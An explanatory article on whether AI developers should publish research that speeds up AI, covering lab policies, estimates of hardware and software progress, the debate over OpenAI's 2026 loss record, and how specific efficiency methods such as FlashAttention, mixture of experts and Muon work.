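# Withholding Research That Speeds Up AI Hardware and Software

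## What the rule says and where it came from

Some AI developers, and some people who monitor them, hold that a lab should not publish research that makes AI improve faster. Anyone can use a published method, and if a better one spreads to every developer, powerful AI arrives sooner. Supporters of the rule believe that people need more time to learn how to control it. The rule covers only publication, so a lab that follows it can still do the research and use the results on its own models.

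If a lab finds a way to train the same model with half the computation, it can publish the full method, as AI researchers have long done by habit, or keep it for its next model. Supporters of the rule want the lab to keep it.

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer goes through enormous amounts of text, predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights after each mistake. In inference, the finished model computes an answer to a user's question. Both require computation on specialized chips, and people in the field call the amount of computation compute. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and in discussions of AI progress the word covers how a model is designed and trained. Frontier developers are companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind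 and Anthropic, which makes Claude, that build models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) named training data, computation and improved algorithms as the three main ingredients of predictable progress in AI. Better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of computation, so researchers also use the term "effective compute" for physical computation multiplied by the gain from better software.

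In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave illustrative numbers that fit the halved training run. Suppose a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. A method that halves the computation, which he calls a 2x "compute multiplier", cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million. Amodei observes that labs use such gains to train smarter models, which are worth so much to them that they spend as much as before, or more. On his numbers, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a lab that kept its $100 million budget would reach about 66% instead of 60%. Any competitor with $100 million that read the paper describing the method and got it to work would also reach about 66%.

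The gain also applies to inference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost customers about a tenth as much to use. According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, as in the halved training run, and occasionally 10x. A lab must therefore repeatedly decide whether to publish.

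### Stronger and weaker versions

The expectation that AI labs would publish less is older than Anthropic. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, committed the company to providing public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research. OpenAI also expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important, but it did not mention speeding up AI as a reason to publish less.

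In March 2023, Anthropic sorted its own research into three areas. Capabilities research is work "aimed at making AI systems generally better at any sort of task", including research that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science checks whether those methods work. Capabilities research is the only area whose results Anthropic said it generally does not publish, because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

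Halving the training run therefore counts as capabilities research by definition, however dull and technical the trick behind it. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, which Anthropic did not list. The company also said openly that it would continue capabilities research, because that research produces the models its safety researchers experiment on. It wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries rather than years or decades, but had to prepare for the outcome it anticipated.

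Outside the companies, Zach Stein-Perlman, who set up AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on their safety practices, has argued for the same idea. He has worded the rule differently each time. In July 2023 he wrote that labs should minimize or delay the diffusion of their capabilities research. Diffusion is the spread of a method from its inventor to others by any route, so this wording covers leaks and departing staff as well as papers.

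Stein-Perlman's wording in *What AI companies should do* (October 2024) is blunter: "Don't publish capabilities research". He then narrowed it to work that boosts "black-box capabilities", meaning roughly what a model can do as judged from its outputs, and singled out "stuff on training". He allowed publication where the work improves safety. He also exempted information about what existing models can and cannot do, citing an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for sharing it. The rule appeared in a footnote, among actions he called "less important or more speculative", while the main text covered matters such as securing model weights against theft.

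By July 2025 the wording had softened again. Stein-Perlman wrote on his scorecard that companies should share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, "but not share some capabilities research". He didn't define "some" in that summary line, where he mostly asked companies to be more open. The line's category, risk information sharing, made up 8% of the total score, compared with 27% for risk assessment, though he cautioned readers that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. He stopped maintaining the site that September.

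Under Anthropic's policy, the lab with the halved training run would keep its recipe private with no end date. Under the July 2023 wording, it could publish after a one-year delay and still comply. Under the 2024 wording, it could publish at once if the method improved safety, but much would depend on who judged that, because cheaper training also makes many safety experiments cheaper. The lab can't apply the 2025 summary until someone specifies which research it covers.

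Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, also distinguished between what researchers release, when they release it, and to whom. The lab could announce that it had halved its costs but omit the recipe, wait eighteen months to publish, or give the recipe to two other companies under contract. Stein-Perlman recommended something like this last option for safety research that also boosts capabilities, because sharing with other labs can sometimes secure most of the benefit with little of the downside. Whittlestone and Ovadya added that few researchers publish the models, data and code that a straightforward replication would need, often for practical or commercial reasons. A lab that withholds a result is therefore becoming less open in a field where almost nobody is fully open.

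### Other reasons for keeping a result back

A lab might withhold the same paper without caring about the speed of AI progress. It might fear misuse, want to protect its profits, or worry about a hostile state. Each motive would lead it to hide somewhat different things from different people.

In the most famous case of withholding, OpenAI's reason was the risk of misuse. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs after training on 8 million web pages. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It therefore kept back the full model, the dataset and the training code, and released a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million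 weights in May and 774 million in August, to give people time to study each one. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it released the full model. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release.

GPT-2 is a poor early example of the rule against publishing capabilities research, though people sometimes cite it as one. OpenAI published the technical paper the same day it announced the model, and the paper is the part that a lab worried about acceleration would have withheld. OpenAI remarked that the innovations behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could control work in the area without slowing down AI as a whole. It presented this slowdown as a problem, whereas people who hold the acceleration view want secrecy because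 it slows AI down.

Delay would also help in different ways in the two cases. Withholding a text generator for nine months helps if somebody uses that time to build defenses against fake text, as security engineers do when they keep a software flaw quiet until a fix is ready. The research that halves a training run gives spammers no particular help, and there is no fix to wait for. If withholding it does any good, it does so by giving people more time before more powerful systems arrive.

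A method that halves a company's largest expense is worth a great deal if no competitor has it, so even a firm that thought AI perfectly harmless would keep it secret. Suspicion of this motive was already part of the dispute over GPT-2. Whittlestone and Ovadya recorded that one critic, Zachary Lipton, had suggested the withholding was either futile or a way to create hype, and they wanted institutions to govern such decisions so that labs could not "use misuse as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves". The same worry applies when labs withhold research because it would speed up AI. That excuse is even more convenient, since it covers the research with the highest commercial value.

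A company can give both commercial secrecy and the risk of speeding up AI as reasons for withholding research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported from internal data that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that sharing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He may well have meant both, but an outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because either one alone would have led to the same deletions.

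A lab can also do the right thing for a selfish reason. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online post, suggests that a lab may keep a useful safety technique private to deny competitors "a free capability boost", but says that withholding such work is probably appropriate anyway, because publishing it risks increasing capabilities.

The national security reason concerns who gets ahead. In a 2025 essay, for example, Amodei argued that the United States and its allies must have better models than China, and that export controls on chips are the way to keep that lead. He did not propose keeping research secret there, but the same reasoning easily extends to it, because doubling a Chinese lab's efficiency would help it roughly as much as doubling its supply of chips. He expected both US and Chinese labs to adopt the efficiency methods of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models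 had prompted the essay, and to use the gains to build smarter models.

Someone motivated by national security would hide the method that halved the training run from Beijing but might happily share it with a competitor in California. Someone who fears acceleration would object to sharing it with the California competitor too, since that company would also build more capable models sooner. A national-security strategist also wants the leading democratic lab to move faster, while someone who fears acceleration would rather it did not.

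### Methods, weights and demonstrations

People also use "publishing" loosely for things other than printing a method, such as releasing a model's weights. A method is knowledge of how to build a model, and it helps only people who have the chips, data and engineers to act on it. Weights are the finished model stored as a file, which anyone with the hardware to run it can use without training anything.

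Releasing a model's weights carries different hazards from publishing how it was trained. In Anthropic's July 2026 position on open-weights models, Amodei wrote that it is very difficult to put guardrails on such models or monitor their use, and that a developer cannot withdraw weights after releasing them. He also called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good, denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on them, and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A company can consistently take that position and keep its training methods secret, and another can release its weights while saying little about how it trained them.

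Demonstrating a capability can speed up other developers even if no method or files are shared, because competitors learn that the goal is achievable and investors see something worth funding. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities "even without publication". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than deploy it to the public. It began deployment only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

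Christiano argued the other way in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He granted that accurate reports of what models can do may draw in more investment. But he argued that the people advancing AI already know their models well, so the reports mostly inform outsiders, including policymakers, and that developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times the harm from acceleration. He was writing about measurements and about agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks in many steps. Part of his case was that investment now uses up easy gains that would otherwise come in a rush later, when time is more precious. He thought this point was weaker for work that makes language models more efficient, such as the halved training run.

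## How hardware and software progress add up

A lab that halves the computation its training run needs gains about as much as a lab whose chips suddenly cost half as much, or one whose investors double its budget. Researchers therefore put all three kinds of gain on a single scale. Hardware progress means getting more computation per dollar or per watt from chips and the systems built from them. Software progress means getting the same model performance from less computation, through better algorithms, code or data. Effective compute combines both with the money:

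effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × software efficiency

Hardware and software gains multiply because better algorithms get more out of every operation, including the extra ones that better hardware provides. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains that the price of hardware determines how many arithmetic operations a lab can buy, and the efficiency of its algorithms determines how much model performance it gets from them. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on a training run at a rate of 10^17 operations per dollar, for 10^25 operations in all. New chips that do 1.5 times as much per dollar raise the total to 1.5 × 10^25. If better algorithms also halve the operations needed for the same performance, the run is equivalent to 3 × 10^25 operations with the old algorithms. Adding the two gains would give only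 2.5 × 10^25, because it would leave out the effect of the better algorithms on the extra operations.

When a new method halves the computation a training run needs, the lab can use the savings in several ways. It can train the same model on the same chips in half the time, as long as the new method keeps the chips as busy as before. It can finish on the old schedule with half the chips and use the other half for experiments. Or it can keep the same chips and schedule and train a model that would otherwise have needed twice the chips, which is what Amodei says labs mostly do.

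Researchers have published a gain of this size before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing computation budget between a larger model and more training text, but it gave too little to the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it with a rule now called the Chinchilla rule, under which model and text grow in equal proportion. Developers needed only to read the paper to adopt the new rule. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the switch alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time.

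### One year's growth

Published growth rates give a rough estimate of combined growth in a typical year. According to Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.41x a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1x a year. Dividing 4.1 by 1.41 implies that spending grew about 2.9x a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that software efficiency grew about 2.83x a year. Multiplying the three rates (2.9 × 1.41 × 2.83) gives combined growth of about 11.6x a year.

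On these figures, spending and software efficiency each double about every eight months, and hardware takes two years. A method that halves the compute needed for a training run therefore equals about eight months of average software progress, or about three and a half months of progress in all three factors together.

The sum is rough. Its hardware figure ends in 2021, and Pilz and colleagues note that specialized chips, such as those that do arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers, improved price performance by up to another factor of ten. They also note that some advances mix hardware and software. Shorter numbers help only if the training method can tolerate them, so the gain could be counted as either hardware or software progress.

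An individual lab can also be far from the average. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model to take more than 10^25 operations to train. With growth of 4.1x a year, a run of that size would have reached about 10^27 operations by mid-2026. But in December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 机器之心. His figure leaves out the experiments that preceded each training run. Even so, Anthropic stayed at the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the computation the trend predicted, so better methods must have made up much of the difference.

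### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers measure software progress by comparing how much computation it took to reach a fixed level of performance in different years. The NanoGPT speedrun is a simple example. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance in the least time, using standardized hardware and changing only the training method. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by 2026. The 33-fold speedup came in 82 steps averaging about 4% each.

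Historical estimates of software progress started with image classifiers. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt public classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the amount needed halved roughly every fifteen months.

Language models needed a different approach, because few had been trained to the same standard under comparable conditions. Ho and colleagues collected published results for models from 2012 to 2023 and measured each model's performance by its loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

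Their starting point was the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and A, B, α and β are constants. Each doubling of N or D reduces the loss by less than the doubling before. Ho and colleagues assumed that software progress makes each weight and each token of text count for a constant percentage more every year. They fitted the rate to their data and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a 1.8x to 6.3x reduction in computation per year.

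Extended back to 2014, their estimate implies that better software was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in computation. Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical computation accounts for slightly under two thirds of that growth.

Ho and colleagues cautioned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain as large as 22,000-fold. Researchers also tended to introduce better algorithms and larger computing budgets together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this would cut the estimate about tenfold. The method also cannot distinguish between algorithms that learn more from the same text and labs collecting better text.

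### Gains that grow with scale

The 2.83x figure rests on the assumption that a better algorithm gives any lab the same multiplier, whatever its budget. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by replacing the components of a small modern language model with older ones and measuring how much more computation the older versions needed. All the component changes together gave less than a tenfold gain, and most gave less than 2x each.

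They also found that such gains overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates gave a predicted improvement of 21.7x over the older baseline design, but the combined model achieved 7.9x. Spending, chips and software multiply together in the formula for effective compute, but two software methods often save the same computation, so a lab that combines two published 2x methods may well get less than 4x.

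Most of the historical gain came from changes that help more at larger training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence and carries a running memory, with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an undemanding level of performance and 29 times less to reach a stricter one, which takes more computation. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated a gain of 352 times. Together, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which also helps more at larger budgets, accounted for 88% of the software progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

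By this estimate, software efficiency grew about 2.1x a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 2.83x estimated by Ho and colleagues, and the yearly growth in effective compute drops from 11.6x to about 8.6x. The new estimate is uncertain because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, and a small error in the slope of either curve becomes large when the curves are extended that far. The reconstruction also leaves out better training data and tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, because the available estimates for them were too uncertain.

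Gundlach and colleagues infer from gains of this kind that the rate of software progress depends on which old algorithm is used as the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. For the same models and budgets, efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the gain over them is a constant 2x.

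The main lesson for a lab deciding whether to publish is that one paper can help some readers much more than others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might save a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations, roughly what a modestly funded group might use, and give a fourfold improvement at 10^25. Publishing such a method would help a university group little and another frontier developer a lot. The method would also be hard to discover without a large budget, because in small trials it looks like a minor improvement or even a loss.

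Davidson doubts that the effect badly distorts the companies' own figures. He guesses that they remeasure their progress every few months and so compare the old and new algorithms at similar budgets, before growth in scale can inflate the result much.

### What the measure leaves out

Counting the operations needed to reach a fixed loss misses several improvements that make AI more useful. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main calculations, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Other changes make long training runs less likely to fail. Gundlach and colleagues list both among the gains that their measure does not capture.

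The largest omission is the training that follows pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, follow instructions and reason at length before it answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the step from conventional models to reasoning models was worth about as much as using ten times more pretraining computation, though it made answers more expensive.

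AI capabilities appear to have started improving faster around the time developers adopted reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning and began to spend more computation on each answer, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Of its four metrics, only the one based on a test called WeirdML V2 showed no change. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions.

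### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. Labs normally keep these losses secret. OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. The "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's chart is the same quantity as the loss.

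GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved its mathematics tests to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to solve important open problems. With natural logarithms, as is standard, a loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% on (geometric) average, and 0.76 means about 47%. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and he expected more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

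Two days later, in METR's analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published points, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the record as rare evidence from inside a closed lab that pretraining was still producing gains.

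The record shows that OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026, but not which factor in the formula was responsible, because loss falls when a lab buys more chips, when chips get cheaper, and when the method improves. Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing some of the work.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposed a less dramatic explanation that fits the same data. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and fixed the problem in early 2026. It then applied two years of accumulated research at once, and afterward used a stock of computing capacity for which it had lacked a working recipe. The flat stretch would then be as unusual as the steep one, and the factor of seven compares the two. If the fall is spread evenly over the whole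 period, METR's slopes give roughly 0.05 a year, about double the earlier pace.

Converting the drop in loss into effective compute is harder still, because nobody knows the floor, the E in the scaling law. Suppose that loss above the floor shrinks with computation at the same exponent, 0.093, as it did for the small models of Gundlach and colleagues. If the floor is zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 7 times the effective compute. If the floor is 0.5, the same step takes about 130 times. These figures show how much the conversion depends on the floor, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. They aren't estimates of OpenAI's actual increase, because the exponent comes from much smaller models trained on other text.

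Some doubts concern the measurements. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the chart would understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The early slope would then be too shallow and the factor of seven too large. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole curve might be an artifact. thezvi doubted this but noted that OpenAI had conceded using little held-out data.

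Comparisons between companies are even harder, since each trains on different text and tests on different data. Microsoft got around this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The record also does not cover reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a development limit on it.

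He shows the problem by comparing the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI uses to rate overall capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives the figures. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1 scored 142.5. A later reasoning model, o3, scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Someone who saw only the loss record would have concluded that OpenAI barely improved between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, but its models improved a great deal by other means.

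### A leader and a follower

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach levels no one has reached before.

Hardware and software progress can sharply lower the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance, which puts it within reach of more people. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

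Amodei's illustrative coding scores, which rise 20 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, can put both effects on one scale. In this example, a follower spends $10 million per model and a leader spends $100 million, and both budgets stay fixed, as in Pilz and colleagues' basic model.

| Situation | Follower ($10 million) | Leader ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any gain | 40% | 60% |
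| Both have a method that halves computation | 46% | 66% |
| Only the leader has the method | 40% | 66% |
| Efficiency has risen tenfold for both | 60% | 80% |

The last row shows the access effect, because the follower now has what only the leader had before. The leader has meanwhile moved on to 80%, so the gap between them has not narrowed. If hardware and software keep improving at the rates in the yearly sum, 1.41x and 2.83x, efficiency rises about fourfold a year and the follower needs about 20 months to reach the leader's earlier level. At the slower software rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, it needs about 25 months.

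Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's first use of a capability and its spread to many others. If the capability is dangerous, such as skill at finding security flaws, governments and the leading developers have that long to prepare defenses. By the time others acquire it, the leader may have reached something more dangerous.

Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone gets efficiency gains equally. Publication helps make this true, and a lab that keeps its method private makes it false, as in the third row of the table. If the follower never found a substitute for the method, it would reach any given score about six months later than it otherwise would. Heim and Pilz list such proprietary advances among the reasons leaders may pull further ahead than the basic model predicts.

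The leader reaches 66% whether or not it publishes. Withholding its method delays the follower but does not, in the short run, delay the first 66% model.

Publishing has a different effect when several developers of similar size each hold a method the others lack. Suppose three labs each spend $100 million and each find a different method that halves computation. If none of them publishes, each trains a model that scores 66%. If all three publish, and the methods combine perfectly, each gets an eightfold gain and trains a model that scores 78%. Real methods overlap, as in the experiment where the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x, and two of the labs may have found the same method independently. Pooling would then produce a smaller gain but would still advance the frontier, whereas a leader sharing its method with a distant follower would not.

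Several things can narrow or widen the leader's advantage, including the performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues describe. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so efficiency gains since then have helped cheap systems but not the best ones. Coding scores can't pass 100% either, so a leader near the top of a test loses its lead on that test as others catch up, even if it remains ahead on harder work.

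Spending has the opposite effect, because the largest developers have historically raised their budgets much faster than everyone else. This widens the gap even if every method is public. The basic model also assumes that each developer uses only the models it trains itself. If a leader releases its weights, a follower can use them without paying for training.

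## Which efficiency research counts

Anthropic's definition of capabilities research includes any work that makes language models more efficient. Read literally, it covers both an optimizer that halves the cost of every large training run and a patch that makes a chatbot respond 1% sooner. Publishing the optimizer could speed up every AI developer in the world, while publishing the patch would have almost no effect. To tell such cases apart, a lab has to look at how each kind of method works and what it saves.

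### Chips, memory and interconnect

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which multiplies large tables of numbers together. On an ordinary processor, fetching the numbers from memory takes more time and energy than multiplying them. Google designed its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), to reduce these fetches. The first version had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers. Each number entered at the edge of the grid and passed from one multiplier to the next, so the chip could use it in many multiplications after fetching it once. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017, two years after the company began using the chip, that it ran trained models 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of its day and did 30 to 80 times as much arithmetic per watt.

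Gains between generations are now smaller. Google announced in April 2025 that its Ironwood TPU delivered twice the performance per watt of its predecessor. Each chip also had 192 gigabytes of memory, six times as much as before, and faster links to its neighbors. The links matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, and chips waste money while they wait for each other's data.

Hardly anyone can reproduce such gains from a paper. Developing a next-generation chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, according to AI researcher Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She adds that chip companies guard their research closely because a leak can decide whether the firm survives. A competitor who reads Ironwood's specifications learns what Google achieved, but still has to design a chip and find a factory to make it.

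### Low-level code and number formats

Better code can improve performance on existing chips. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, speeds up attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the others. A text of 8,000 tokens yields a table of up to 64 million scores. Standard code wrote this table to the chip's large, slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, adds each tile's contribution to the result, and discards the scores. It does nearly the same arithmetic but moves far less data to and from the slow memory.

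Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as with ordinary code. They trained BERT-large only 15% faster than the previous record, which engineers had set with heavily tuned code. Frontier developers employ people to do this tuning, so 15% is probably the better guide to what they would gain.

DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic for its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Each number takes half the memory, and chips can multiply roughly twice as many per second, so the method can save at most about half the memory and half the arithmetic time. Rounding errors can build up over a long run. To limit them, DeepSeek's engineers scaled small blocks of numbers separately, so that one very large value would not ruin the precision of the rest, and added up the products in a more precise format. In their trials, the loss stayed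 within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

### Architectures and optimizers

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process it. DeepSeek reported in January 2024 that a model of this type with 16 billion weights matched Llama 2 7B, a conventional model from Meta, with about 40% of the computation.

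Developers have since pushed the ratio much further. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, according to Clark in *Import AI 421*. The design saves arithmetic but not memory, since any token may need any expert. At 8 bits per weight, Kimi K2 would need six Ironwood chips just to store its weights.

Sparse attention similarly saves computation by skipping many of the comparisons between tokens. In a method that DeepSeek published in February 2025, the model groups earlier tokens into blocks, summarizes each block with little computation, and uses the summaries to pick the most relevant blocks. It then compares the current token in full only with the tokens in those blocks and with its nearest neighbors. On texts of 64,000 tokens, training ran 9 times as fast in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions,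 and 6 times as fast in the backward pass, where the computer works out the corrections. The gain is smaller on shorter texts, which have fewer comparisons to skip. That September, DeepSeek released a model with a later version of sparse attention and cut its prices by more than half.

An optimizer is the rule that turns those corrections into changes to the weights. Adam, the usual choice for most of the past decade, sets a step size for each weight separately. A newer optimizer called Muon treats a layer's corrections as one table and evens them out, so that a few dominant directions don't take up nearly all the learning. Keller Jordan developed it in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun. In February 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as Adam's standard variant to reach the same loss, and it later trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. The change takes a few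 dozen lines of code and reduces the compute needed to train a model, but not the compute needed to run it afterward.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually starts with a problem whose answer can be checked. The model writes a group of attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that group even though generating it took as much compute as any other.

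DAPO, a March 2025 method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these uninformative groups and keeps generating until it has enough mixed ones. It also makes several smaller changes, such as a milder penalty for answers that run too long. A model with 32 billion weights scored 30% on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians with the basic method and 50% with all the changes. Discarding uninformative groups contributed the last 8 points of that gain. DeepSeek had reached 47% with a model of the same size, in about twice as many training steps.

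The method probably saves less than half the computation, because replacing the discarded groups requires generating extra answers. The team released its code and data with the paper, which makes the method easy to reuse.

### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips pool their corrections after every step, which requires very fast links between them. Alternatively, each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. The company Prime Intellect used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. The sites exchanged results once every 100 steps, in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones, which cut traffic by a factor of 400. The chips were still busy about 83% of the time.

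This method saves no computation. A developer with one well-connected data center would gain nothing from it and might lose a little. It helps developers whose chips are spread across several sites, for instance because no single site has enough electricity. It would also help anyone who wanted to hide a large training run from inspectors. In April 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team examined whether such covert training could undermine international limits on AI.

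### Cheaper inference

To produce a token, a model must read the weights it uses from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from one reading. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. The large model accepts the tokens up to the first one that fails the check, under a rule that leaves its output probabilities unchanged. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported in November 2022 that this made a model two to three times as fast. Speculative decoding saves time but not computation, since the large model does some work on tokens that it then rejects.

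Methods that speed up inference are useful for training as well as for running products, because a reasoning model generates enormous numbers of answers during reinforcement learning. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Cheaper inference would let a lab with such models do more research for the same money.

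### Why hardware and software are hard to separate

Several of these software methods work well only because they suit existing chips. DeepSeek's sparse attention picks whole blocks of neighboring tokens, partly because GPUs, the graphics chips most developers use to train models, read neighboring data much faster than scattered data. Muon evens out its table with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do faster than the textbook procedure.

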